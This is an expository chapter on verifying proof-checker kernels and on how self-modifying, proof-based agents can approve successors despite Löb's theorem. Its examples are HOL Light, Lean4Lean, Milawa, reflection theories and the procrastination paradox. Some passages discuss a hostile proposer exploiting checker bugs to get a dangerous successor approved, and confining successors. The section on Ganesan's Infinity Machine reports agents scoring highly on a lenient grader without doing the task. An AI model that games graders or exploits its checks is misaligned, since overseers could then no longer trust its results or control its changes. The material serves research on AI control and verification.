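In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) distinguishes the worry that a proof assistant's logic may be inconsistent from the worry that its program may be faulty. He gives examples of both from early versions of HOL, a family of proof assistants named after higher-order logic. In this logic, every expression has a type, and variables can stand for functions and properties as well as individual objects.

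The faults in the program were failures of (a). Some functions did not rename variables when they should have, so two different variables could end up with the same name.

The fault in the logic was a rule that let a constant's definition mention a type that did not appear in the constant itself. For example, the rule allowed c to be defined as "any two objects of type α are equal", where α can be any type. Then c is true if α has one object and false if it has two. Since c is the same constant in both cases, the logic proves a contradiction. A checker that applied the rules perfectly would have accepted the proof, so (a) can hold while (b) fails.

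### Harrison's two theorems about HOL Light

HOL Light is a later member of the family. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml, can create theorems, so the kernel plays the part of the checker. Harrison modelled most of this code inside HOL Light's own logic, which has ten basic rules of inference and three axioms, and set out to prove that the logic is consistent. Since Gödel's second theorem rules this out for a consistent logic, Harrison proved two nearby results instead:

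1. HOL with one extra axiom about sets proves that HOL is consistent.
2. HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs build a model that assigns a set to each type and, to each expression, an element of its type's set. They then show that the rules derive only true statements from true statements. Everything provable is therefore true in the model, but some statements are false in it, so those statements can't be proved.

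The hard part is finding enough sets for the model. The axiom of infinity states, in effect, that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, the model needs only one individual. Every type built from that individual is finite, and all these finite sets fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL can prove exists. With the axiom, the model needs the set of natural numbers, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one collection is large enough to hold them all, so Harrison added an axiom that such a collection exists.

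Ordinary set theory proves the new axiom, so few mathematicians would object to it. But if HOL is consistent, it cannot prove the axiom, because doing so would let it prove its own consistency. The axiom supplies the part of (b) that HOL lacks.

The second theorem needs no extra axiom, and programmers can still learn a lot from it. Harrison reports that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers involved renaming variables, and that such bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. An agent would gain less, because it could use the theorem only for a successor whose logic cannot prove that there are infinitely many numbers.

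Harrison's model of the kernel left out the rules for making definitions and simplified some features of OCaml. One known gap was that OCaml programs could alter a piece of text after creating it, which weakened the protection around the kernel's data. HOL Light had also checked these proofs about its own kernel, so a bug in HOL Light might have let a false result through. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would show up in this proof. Isabelle, a differently built proof assistant, could also recheck the work.

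### Definitions, compiled code and Candle

*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extends Harrison's work to the rules for defining new types and constants, including the restriction that rules out the contradictory constant c. Its main theorem is that anything provable from a set of axioms is true in every model of those axioms.

They call this property soundness, but it is weaker than (b). If the axioms have no model, every sentence, including 0 = 1, is trivially true in every model. A proof of consistency must therefore also show that a model exists. Kumar and colleagues handled this by stating their theorems under two assumptions about sets, without adding any axioms to HOL.

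The first assumption is that some relation obeys the usual basic laws of set membership. HOL can prove this, using natural numbers as the sets. A number n is a member of m when digit n of m in binary is 1, counting from the right and starting at 0. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its members are 0 and 2. Every set in this system is finite, which is enough for HOL without the axiom of infinity.

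Full HOL needs the second assumption, that one of the sets is infinite. No one can give an example inside HOL that satisfies both assumptions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues explain in *HOL with Definitions*, an earlier version of the work, that building such a model in HOL would let HOL prove its own consistency. According to the later paper, the verified prover Milawa needed no such assumption because its logic is weaker than HOL.

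Most of the work went into details unrelated to Gödel's theorems. The proof that type definitions are safe took about 400 lines of proof script, and the one for constants took about 200. Harrison's main lemma on substituting one type for another had taken 377 lines, much of it on clashes between variable names. Kumar and colleagues reduced their version to 47 lines by moving the work on names into two other lemmas totalling 166 lines. The assumption that an infinite set exists takes one line, and further work in HOL could not remove it.

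They also wrote a version of the HOL Light kernel in CakeML, a programming language whose behaviour is formally defined, and proved that each of its functions, given proper inputs, finishes and produces only valid theorems. Kumar (2016), a Cambridge dissertation, combined a kernel of this kind with a verified CakeML compiler. The long-term aim was an interactive prover, compiled to machine code, that provably never prints a false theorem.

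Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, carries out this plan in a verified implementation of HOL Light. Its correctness theorem covers the machine code that the processor runs, so it is a much stronger form of (a) than Harrison's. It makes no progress toward (b), because the team did the proof in HOL4, a proof assistant that uses the same higher-order logic as HOL Light.

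### Lean4Lean

Lean is a proof assistant whose logic treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. Its kernel therefore checks a proof by working out the expression's type. The official kernel is written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2026) presents a second complete checker, written in Lean itself, and a partial proof in Lean that this checker is correct.

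The new checker is fast enough for practical use. In Carneiro's tests, it checked Mathlib (Lean's main mathematics library) and its dependencies in about 59 minutes, compared with about 45 minutes for the C++ kernel.

Carneiro has verified the main body of the type checker. If it reports that an expression has a certain type, the expression has that type under Lean's rules, which he states formally. This is claim (a) for a fixed library of definitions. He has not yet verified the treatment of inductive types, such as the natural numbers, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. He also has not verified the function that adds new definitions and theorems to the library, and the kernel can't be used without it.

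The mathematics behind (a) has gaps too. In his 2019 thesis on Lean's logic, Carneiro claimed to prove that an expression has essentially only one type, but one of the lemmas contained an error. He still believes the result and now lists it as a conjecture that the verification needs in some form.

Carneiro also needed the checker to finish on every input. For logics like Lean's, proving this generally requires assumptions roughly as strong as the logic itself, so Gödel's theorem is again an obstacle. Lean's rules also allow some calculations that never end. Carneiro therefore added a counter that stops the checker after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib. If the checker reaches this limit, it does not accept the proof, so the limit doesn't affect (a).

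Claim (b) remains unproved. The 2019 thesis showed that an earlier version of Lean is consistent relative to ZFC plus axioms for "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Lean 4 has new features that this proof doesn't directly cover. Nobody had formalised the soundness proof as of January 2026, according to the abstract of that month's POPL talk, *Lean4Lean*. Carneiro plans to do so using a large-cardinal assumption, so even the finished result will depend on that assumption.

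### Bugs in proof-checker kernels

The work on Lean4Lean exposed a bug in the official kernel. Each Lean expression carries a 20-bit number that helps the kernel tell whether the expression contains certain variables. In a deeply enough nested expression, this number exceeded 20 bits. The code then reported an error but continued with the value 0, so the kernel treated an expression that contained a variable as if it had none. This made it possible to prove that two different levels in Lean's hierarchy of types are the same.

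Carneiro found this by failing to prove a theorem about the code and working backwards to an input that broke it. The developers changed the code so that it crashes instead of carrying on. Carneiro says the repair doesn't solve everything, and the verification of Lean4Lean still relies on an unsound assumption about this record.

Others found more bugs in the summer of 2026, some of them with the help of AI. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found using GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean is processing the file, and a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The attack worked only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. It did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

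Comparator did not stop the next one. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report. According to Lean, the kernel had skipped a type check when handling certain inductive types nested inside others.

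Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* noted that the false disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker. Kumar had written it to exploit two unrelated bugs, one in the Lean kernel and one in nanoda.

In September, Lean marked a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, traces the error to a function that cuts pieces out of text and reports that the kernel was not at fault. Anyone who relies on Lean's mark is therefore trusting more code than the kernel.

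These bugs concern (a). In each case the software accepted an invalid proof, and none of them is evidence that Lean's theory is false. But the line between logical errors and implementation errors is less clear for Lean than for HOL Light. Harrison points out that the two can be hard to tell apart when nobody has specified the logic rigorously. Carneiro acknowledges that the formal theory does not yet specify what inductive types add to Lean. The Collatz bug came from inductive types, and the verified part of Lean4Lean would not have ruled it out.

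An untrusted proposer could use a bug of this kind to get any action approved, including the creation of a dangerous successor. Harrison's reassurance that a bug is unlikely to turn up in exactly the wrong proof applies only to honest mistakes. A capable, hostile proposer would search for bugs, and Kumar's example shows that such a proposer could defeat two checkers at once. The July bugs are also a reason to run the proposer in a separate process from the checker, which would have blocked Hulin's attack but not Kumar's.

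More checkers and better tests make such attacks harder. Lean's Kernel Arena runs independent checkers on files they should accept and files they should reject, and its organisers are asking for more files that checkers should reject. A complete proof of (a) would be better because it would cover inputs nobody has thought of. Of the three claims, (a) is also the only one that an agent could hope to prove in full about a successor that uses the agent's own logic.

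### Whether the target theorem expresses the goal

Suppose a checker approves a sorting program only if it is given a proof that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The proof is valid and the theorem is true, so (a) and (b) both hold, but the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Harrison's 2006 talk describes a "robust" view of proof assistants, on which provers do have bugs but mistakes in specification and modelling are more likely. Experts make such mistakes even when specifying a logic. Kumar and colleagues found several errors in an earlier formal description of what HOL statements mean. They also tested their own definition of set membership by constructing an example that satisfies it, since theorems about a definition that nothing satisfies would be true but worthless.

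The same problem affects (a), because someone has to define what counts as a valid proof before anyone can verify a checker. Goertzel (2026), in *AI-written Metamath verifier take II*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex completed a verifier, written in Lean, for the proof language Metamath. Two existing Metamath checkers interpret the rules slightly differently, so the new one has modes to match each. A proof that the new verifier is correct would have to specify which interpretation of the rules it uses.

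An agent can settle part of (c) for its successor. By examining the new checker's code, it can prove that the checker demands a proof of φ(o′, a′) rather than a weaker sentence. It can also prove how φ relates to its own function EU, as lines 1 and 2 of the licensing derivation require. But it cannot prove that EU captures what its designers wanted, because their wishes appear in the formal language only as EU.

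## Keeping the checker fixed or replacing it with one that accepts no more

The designers of a proof-checking agent believe that its theory is sound, but the agent can't prove this. The designers can avoid the problem by writing a different approval rule into the agent's code. The rule allows certain changes without a proof of the usual target theorem, and the designers justify it themselves from outside the theory.

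Under the usual rule, an agent that keeps its checker exactly as it is still can't install a cleverer proposer, even though nobody has to trust the proposer. Installing it is a choice about which program to run next, so the agent must prove that the resulting machine will do at least as well as the fallback action. That machine will act on proofs in T that nobody has found yet, so the derivation again needs line 4, the claim that T's theorems about the value of actions are true.

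The designers don't have this difficulty. Their argument for the agent holds for any proposer, so they can let the agent swap proposers without a proof. Deciding how much else to leave open to change is harder.

### Re-checking every proof

In the most cautious arrangement, the successor only proposes actions. It searches for good ones and gives each to the parent with a proof. The parent carries out the action itself, and only after checking the proof in its own theory, T. The successor can therefore reason internally in any logic, even an inconsistent one.

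The parent never needs line 4 for these decisions, since it always has a concrete proof to check. But it has to check every line of every proof, so a successor that finds proofs a thousand times faster is no help once checking takes up all the available time. The successor also has to be able to communicate with the parent. A space probe whose checker stayed on Earth would have to wait for a reply before every move.

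The designers must also ensure that the successor does nothing but think. A running program might interfere with other programs on the same machine, as in Hulin's attack on Lean. The parent's proof-checking does not solve the problem of confining the successor.

Under this arrangement, the successor can improve the search for proofs, but not how fast the parent checks them, the form they must be written in, or the theory they use.

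### A checker that nobody may alter

A successor that has to act by itself can carry a copy of the parent's checker. Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, illustrate this with an operating system that must always satisfy some safety property, such as never overwriting a certain file, but that can also replace itself with an updated version. It installs an update only if the update passes two tests:

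- A valid proof shows that the new version is safe until it invokes its own replacement mechanism.
- The new version's replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is identical to the present one, or the new version has no such mechanism at all.

The proof in the first test covers only what the new version does between its installation and the next update, not later versions or the proofs that will come with them. It is therefore ordinary program verification, which does not require T to prove its own soundness.

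The designers complete the argument by induction. They verify that the original version is safe until its first update. Its mechanism installs a new version only with a valid proof that the new version is safe until it is replaced. Valid proofs in T have true conclusions, so the new version is safe for that period. It has the same mechanism, so the same argument applies to every later version.

This argument relies on the checker program and T both being sound. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the designers need to establish this only once and can do so in a stronger theory. For the logic HOL, the two researchers wrote software for the proof assistant HOL4 that takes a sentence φ and proves "if φ is provable in HOL, then φ". The proof assumes that a certain very large infinite set exists, which HOL cannot prove if HOL is consistent. The operating system never uses this assumption.

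The example was only an illustration. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess MIRI's recent papers. One noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not worked through a self-updating program and seemed to have no runnable proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed and said that Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but that unpolished parts of HOL had slowed it.

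Requiring an identical mechanism rules out good changes along with bad ones. The system can't make its checker faster, rewrite it for a new processor, accept a more compact style of proof or adopt a stronger theory. It can't repair a bug in the checker either, so people would have to fix it, and the faulty checker would go on approving updates until they did.

An update could also leave the checker's code unchanged but alter the code that passes proofs to it, so the definition of "safe" must rule out interfering with the replacement mechanism. The two tests establish only safety. An update that deleted every useful feature and the replacement mechanism could pass both.

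Another reviewer suggested giving an agent a modular structure, with axioms that let it improve some components as long as they kept certain fairly weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and "quickly found that it doesn't help with this problem". He gave no details, but one likely reason is that a modular structure helps with every part of the agent except the part that approves changes, where the Löbian obstacle arises.

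Soares also said that MIRI's researchers saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, but granted that such symptoms are "often easy enough to treat in isolation". An engineer who only needs a safe way to install updates might be content to treat only the symptom.

### A fixed kernel in practice

A recent research agent has a fixed checker of this kind, although it relies on tests instead of proofs. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system built on Claude models with two parts. The "genome" contains everything the agent may rewrite, including its prompts, its tools and its procedure for proposing changes to itself. The "kernel", which the agent cannot edit, contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

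A proposed change may affect at most 12 files, all in the genome, and must leave the kernel's files identical byte for byte. The kernel then grades the changed agent on two sets of tasks. It accepts the change only if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times what it was. If a score rises by more than 0.3, a person has to review the change first.

In six days of October 2026, the system beat the best published results on four open problems in quantum information. Its ability to modify itself contributed little. The agent tried once to adopt a playbook of advice it had written for itself, but the kernel rejected it as too expensive. Ganesan was also changing the surrounding software by hand, and reports that these changes were decisive for several results. Three times they included new sets of search strategies, which count as kernel changes under the system's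 rules, so the agent was not allowed to make some of the improvements that mattered.

The fixed kernel also did not ensure that the scoring programs measured the right thing. Four times, agents got a high score from a lenient scoring program without altering it or doing the task as intended. They usually did so within a single round.

### Conservative replacement in Milawa

Conservative replacement lets the successor have a new checker, provided the new checker can be shown to accept only sentences that the old one could have accepted. The theorem prover Milawa works this way. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa starts with a very simple checker and replaces it with a series of more powerful ones.

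Milawa's kernel consists of 1,700 lines of Lisp code, of which the first 800 define the original checker. This checker accepts only proofs written out in full using the basic rules of Milawa's logic. The "switch" command replaces it with a checker that the user has written. Before the kernel carries out the command, the user must prove a "fidelity claim" that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, the original checker would accept some proof of φ.

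For example, the original checker has no rule for turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". But it accepts "not P, or P" as a basic step, and it has a rule that takes "P or Q" and "not P, or R" and gives "Q or R". When R is P, this rule gives "Q or P". The next checker allows the swap as a single step. To justify this step, Davis wrote a function that builds the longer derivation and proved that the original checker accepts whatever the function builds. Milawa doesn't have to run this function when it later uses the shortcut, because the fidelity claim only requires that the longer proof exist.

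Davis would have preferred to verify the most powerful checker in one step, but the full-length proof would have been impractically large. So he introduced the checkers in levels, each shortening proofs enough to make verifying the next one practical. The table gives the size of the proof of one moderately difficult theorem about Milawa's own evaluator when written for each level. Sizes are in millions of "conses", the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

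| Level | What the checker newly accepts | Proof size (million conses) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Not completed; over 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | Simple propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Records of which terms are equivalent | 1,049 | 3,120 |
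| 6 | The core method for splitting into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Records of the main steps in rewriting | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

Level 2 takes almost nine hours to check what level 11 checks in under three minutes. By level 11, the checker is a theorem prover, since one step of a proof can be a sequence of automated methods. The complete series of proofs contains 13,563 theorems and fills 8.4 GB.

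### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

□_new φ means that the new checker accepts some proof of φ, and □_old φ means the same for the original checker. The fidelity claim is □_new φ → □_old φ, so if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, the original checker also accepts some proof of φ. Löb's theorem instead concerns sentences of the form □φ → φ, in which the existence of a proof of φ implies φ itself. If the two checkers are the same, the fidelity claim becomes □_old φ → □_old φ, which is trivially provable.

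Milawa therefore never has to prove that its own logic is sound. Davis and Myreen proved this in HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's. They also proved that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system they wrote for the purpose, runs the kernel correctly. The verified part of Jitawa is about 8,200 x86 machine instructions.

The final theorem is that, on any input, Milawa either stops with an error message or finishes without having printed any false formula as a theorem. This covers every checker that a user could install with the switch command, including ones nobody has written yet. As in the operating-system example, the designers prove soundness once, in a stronger theory, and the system proves only what its approval rule requires.

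The verification revealed two small bugs, neither of which seemed to allow a false theorem to be proved. Both were in the main text of Davis's dissertation, which many careful people had read. Davis and Myreen estimated the total effort at about four person-years. Anyone relying on the result still has to trust HOL4, the formal description of the processor, the operating system and the definitions used to state the theorem.

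The designers need to believe that the original theory is sound, not just consistent. A consistent theory can prove a false fidelity claim, because the claim is that certain proofs exist and so is not a Π1 sentence. For example, the theory made by adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA is consistent but unsound. It proves that PA proves everything, and therefore that the extended theory does too. It then proves the fidelity claim for any new checker, even one that accepts 0 = 1. An agent using this theory could replace a consistent checker with one that approves every action.

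Under conservative replacement, a successor can check proofs faster and accept much shorter ones, but it cannot accept a proof of any new theorem. It cannot add an axiom, even a well-justified one. It may also lose theorems, and Davis and Myreen note that even a checker that accepts no proofs would be safe to install, though useless.

In Milawa, the rest of the kernel is fixed too. Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4 that Milawa could safely accept certain function definitions without the usual proof that the functions always finish. The switch command cannot make this change, because the kernel handles definitions outside the replaceable checker. Only the designers could make it, and they chose not to, because the kernel might then run forever.

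Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a more permissive rule for a prover like Milawa. The rule would require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, instead of a proof that the old checker could have accepted it. A successor could then prove new theorems, but its parent would need extra assumptions to approve it. Fallenstein and Kumar left comparing the two rules for future work.

### Amin's tower of gates

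Part of the approval mechanism is permanently fixed in both the operating system and Milawa. Amin, whose proof-checked changes to an interpreter were described earlier, has built a system in which every approval rule can change.

The system is a tower of interpreters. The interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program, the one at level 2 runs the interpreter at level 1, and so on. Some older programming languages gave programs free access to the levels above them, which made the programs very hard to reason about. Amin cites a result by Mitchell Wand that, in one such setting, two programs are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from their variable names. Even a simplification that looks harmless could therefore change what a program does.

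Amin's tower has a gate between each level and the next. The gate tests every proposed change against a policy stored in the level above. A program can also propose a change to the policy, but that proposal must pass the gate one level further up, which has its own policy. In the working example, the policy requires a Lean proof that the change is a "conservative extension", meaning that programs which already worked keep their results.

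Each gate in the tower can be changed, but Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, is outside the tower. A program can therefore change what it has to prove, but not what counts as a proof. A policy of conservative extension also forbids changing any existing result, even a wrong one.

Conservative extension differs from conservative replacement, and would be a dangerous condition to apply to a proof checker. It lets an interpreter do new things, such as evaluating (2 3 4) to 24. Suppose a checker stops with an error when given an invalid proof. A change that made it accept some of these proofs instead could preserve every result it had already given, and so count as a conservative extension. The change would violate Milawa's fidelity claim if the checker then accepted a sentence that has no valid proof.

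Amin does not claim to have a general theory of such systems. The paper's open questions include the proof theory of repeated reflection and which combinations of system and gate can never work together.

### From "provable" to "safe"

Suppose an agent wants to build a successor whose checker is a conservative replacement for its own. From the fidelity claim, the agent can conclude that its own theory T proves that the successor's actions are at least as good as the fallback action. But it can't conclude that they *are* at least as good, because that requires line 4 for T.

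In the earlier numerical example, a provably faithful checker would leave the successor's provable value at 0, so the agent would still reject the successor under the usual rule. Conservative replacement works only because the designers tell the agent to accept a weaker statement: that the successor will take only actions that T proves acceptable. They must also require the successor's checker to look for the right target theorem.

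Weaver considers turning this weaker statement into a general rule that whenever a machine may act on a sentence A, it may also act on □A, the statement that A is provable in its theory T. He tests the rule on four situations in which a machine seems entitled to act but can't.

He uses "naturalistic trust" for the earlier case, in which the assistant has a proof that the machine hasn't seen. In "reflective trust", the machine itself shows that A has a proof, but the proof is too long to write out. In both cases the machine has established □A, so the new rule lets it act.

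The rule does not help with "reflectively coherent trust", where the machine needs "for all n, A(n)" but has proved that each instance is provable, or "for all n, □A(n)". The rule would accept □(for all n, A(n)), which is the different claim that a single proof covers every n.

In Weaver's earlier example, where A(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T", the universal statement is Con(T), so the new rule would require a proof of □Con(T). But T proves Gödel's second theorem about itself, namely "if Con(T) is provable, then T is inconsistent". If T proved □Con(T), it would therefore prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory does not do.

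"Disjunctive trust" is a problem Cameron Freer suggested to Weaver, in which the machine has proved "A or □A". The machine is entitled to act if A is true, and the new rule also entitles it to act if A is provable. But it may be unable to prove either A or □A separately, and the rule does not cover the disjunction.

Con(T) is an example here too. T proves "Con(T) or □Con(T)", because if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(T). If T is sound, it proves neither Con(T) nor □Con(T). Letting the machine act on □□A, □□□A and so on does not help, since a sound T proves none of these for Con(T) either.

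Weaver shows that if the machine instead ignored the word "provable" wherever it appears, it could act on falsehoods. PA proves "if Con(PA) is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable". Deleting "is provable" from both halves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver's own solution replaces provability with a notion he calls assertibility.

Acting on □A helps an agent build successors, but only for a limited number of generations. Suppose that parent and successor both use T and that the successor acts only on proofs of its target theorem. For each observation, the parent can prove that the successor's action is provably at least as good as its fallback action. Because the model has finitely many observations, the parent can combine these results into a proof that its own target theorem is provable. Under the new rule, the parent can build the successor once it has this proof.

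But if the successor also follows the new rule, it may act on a proof of □φ instead of φ. The parent can then show only □□φ, which its rule does not cover. The designers could let the parent act on □□φ as well, but its successor would still have to stop at □φ. Each agent must accept one fewer □ than its parent, so the last agent in the line cannot build another proof-based agent this way.

### Leaving the belief in soundness outside the logic

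A more radical response is that there is no obstacle. Any agent that acts on its own proofs already relies on their conclusions being true of the world. On this view, the agent could never formally prove that they are, because their truth depends on what their symbols refer to, which the formal system doesn't determine. Löb's theorem confirms that soundness can't be settled within the logic. The agent should rely on valid proofs from other agents just as it relies on its own. It could then delegate work to a more powerful assistant without proving that their shared logic is sound.

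The main objection is that this doesn't explain what the agent would do differently. If its code stays the same, the agent still has to prove the target theorem before it builds a successor, and it still can't. Adding the belief as a new axiom, "T is sound", gives a stronger theory. An agent using that theory can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that also uses the new axiom. An axiom stating that the whole enlarged theory is sound, including the axiom itself, would make the theory inconsistent.

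Letting both agents believe "T is sound" while accepting only proofs in T doesn't avoid the obstacle, because building a successor is itself an action. A parent that may act only on proofs in T can't use the extra belief to approve its successor. If the parent may use the belief but the successor may not, the successor is weaker than its parent and can't approve a successor like itself.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "trust". Defenders of the view think that an agent which acts on its own conclusions obviously trusts itself, so any definition that implies otherwise must be wrong. Their critics use "trust" to mean a willingness to hand over important tasks, which is what an approval rule controls. Under the first definition, the agent does trust itself, but its code still prevents it from building the successor.

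The proposal to leave soundness outside the logic does describe what designers do when they install a fixed checker or write Milawa's switch command. They keep their belief in the theory's soundness outside the theory and write code that relies on it. But they also have to specify which changes the code will accept, and the proposal doesn't include a rule for that.

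## Adding an axiom that the successor's theory is sound

If the agent lacks only its designers' belief that the theory is sound, the designers could add that belief as an axiom. The axiom has to be about the theory the successor will use. An agent that wants to keep the same theory when it rewrites itself therefore needs a theory with an axiom asserting that theory's own soundness.

### A theory that asserts its own soundness

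Gödel's diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such an axiom, even though the axiom refers to the full list of axioms, which includes the axiom itself. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) use the lemma in *Feferman's completeness theorem* to define series of theories whose axioms refer to other theories in the series. The same technique works for a single theory that refers to itself.

An arithmetic formula can describe a theory by picking out the codes of its axioms. Let A(x, y) mean "y is the code of an axiom of ZFC, or of a reflection axiom for the theory that the formula with code x describes". By the lemma, there is a formula Ax(y) that is equivalent to A(the code of Ax, y). The theory T that Ax describes contains all of ZFC and, for each formula φ(n), the axiom "for all n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". A program can recognise the axioms just by checking their form.

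T is well defined, but its axioms include □φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares show how this inconsistency would affect an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button. The outcome is worth 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. At each step the agent can press or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The fallback action is to press.

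Before it may wait, the agent needs a proof that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing. Its proposer can supply one:

1. If the agent waits now, it will run the same code at the next step.
2. At that step it will either press or wait.
3. If it presses, the outcome is worth 1.
4. If it waits, its checker will have accepted a proof in T that waiting is worth at least 1.
5. Whatever T proves is true, so in that case too the outcome is worth 1.
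6. Waiting now is therefore worth 1, the same as pressing.

The checker accepts the proof and the agent waits. Every later step is the same, so the same proof passes each time and the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Only step 5, the new axiom, is at fault. We can also see the inconsistency of T directly. T proves from the agent's code that the agent waits at every step and so never presses the button, but T also proves that the agent eventually presses it.

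A commenter on the forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously, because many systems of reasoning fail on decision problems that go on forever, and it seems unreasonable to demand correct answers to them. The commenter was remarking on how much persuading people would need, not judging the problem's importance. A deadline would not help this agent, though. Its theory is inconsistent however many steps remain, so a proof that waiting is fine exists even at the last step.

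### The button as a test

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument for the paradox relies only on an agent having enough trust in its successor's reasoning. They add that versions of this argument had already exposed problems in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs.

A theory can fail this test without being inconsistent. Suppose each agent in a line uses a different theory, and each waits because it has a proof that some later agent will press the button. If no agent ever presses it, every proof has a false conclusion, so every theory is unsound. If the theories are sound and an agent presses whenever it lacks such a proof, some agent must eventually press. A researcher who has proved that a new scheme is consistent therefore still has to check whether it passes the button test.

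Endless delay can also come from the approval rule, even when the underlying theory is an ordinary one such as PA. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a forum guide to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, describes a rule that counts an action as acceptable if it is safe or if the theory proves that it is acceptable. Nothing in this rule forces a chain of approvals to end in a safe action, although the rule seems to allow only chains of finite length. The definition makes "if this action is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable" trivially true, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves that the action is acceptable. This holds for every action, including unsafe ones. "Acceptable" has become a version of Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability.

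An agent that uses plain ZFC passes the button test. It cannot take step 5, so the argument for waiting fails and the agent takes its fallback action, which is to press. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The solution is crude. If pressing now were worth 0.9 and pressing at the next step were worth 1, the agent would still press now, because it could not prove by this argument that its next version would do at least as well as its fallback. The good result also depends on the designers having made "press" the fallback. If the fallback were "do nothing", an agent with a lazy proposer would do nothing forever.

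### Descending theories

The simplest way to keep line 4 and avoid the inconsistency is to give each theory axioms stating that a weaker one is sound. Fallenstein and Soares, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, start with T0 = ZFC. T1 is ZFC plus the uniform reflection principle for ZFC, T2 is T1 plus the principle for T1, and so on. Each new set of axioms concerns a theory that is already defined, so the definition needs no self-reference.

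All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is the assumption mathematicians usually make to prove ZFC consistent. Such a cardinal provides a set in which all of ZFC's axioms hold. Everything ZFC proves is then true in that set, so T1's new axioms hold there too, and so does everything T1 proves. The same argument works for T2 and every later theory, so even a million levels require no further assumption.

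Suppose an agent uses T7 and its proposer suggests a faster version of the agent, which has to use T6. For each φ(n), T7 has the axiom "for all n, if T6 proves φ(n), then φ(n)", which gives line 4 of the licensing derivation. If the agent can also prove the facts about the environment in lines 1 and 2, it can license the change. The new agent can license a successor that uses T5 in the same way. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0, which is ZFC, and the series has no weaker theory left. This last agent can still act on proofs and build a machine with a fixed policy. ZFC also proves the soundness of much weaker theories such as PA, so the agent could license a few more successors, but they would lose most of ZFC's mathematics.

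Correcting one inefficient line of code uses up a level, just as a complete redesign does. Even doing nothing can be a problem, because an agent that stays at T7 in effect becomes a successor that uses T7. It can't approve that successor, so it can stay at T7 only if staying is its fallback action.

These agents pass the button test. Suppose that an agent that waits passes the choice to an agent one level down. The T7 agent can prove that a T6 agent will either press the button or have a true theorem that waiting is fine, so it may wait, and so may the next six agents. The T0 agent has no lower theory to rely on. If it waited and remained unchanged, it would never press the button, and a theorem of ZFC would be false. So if ZFC is sound, the button is pressed after at most seven delays.

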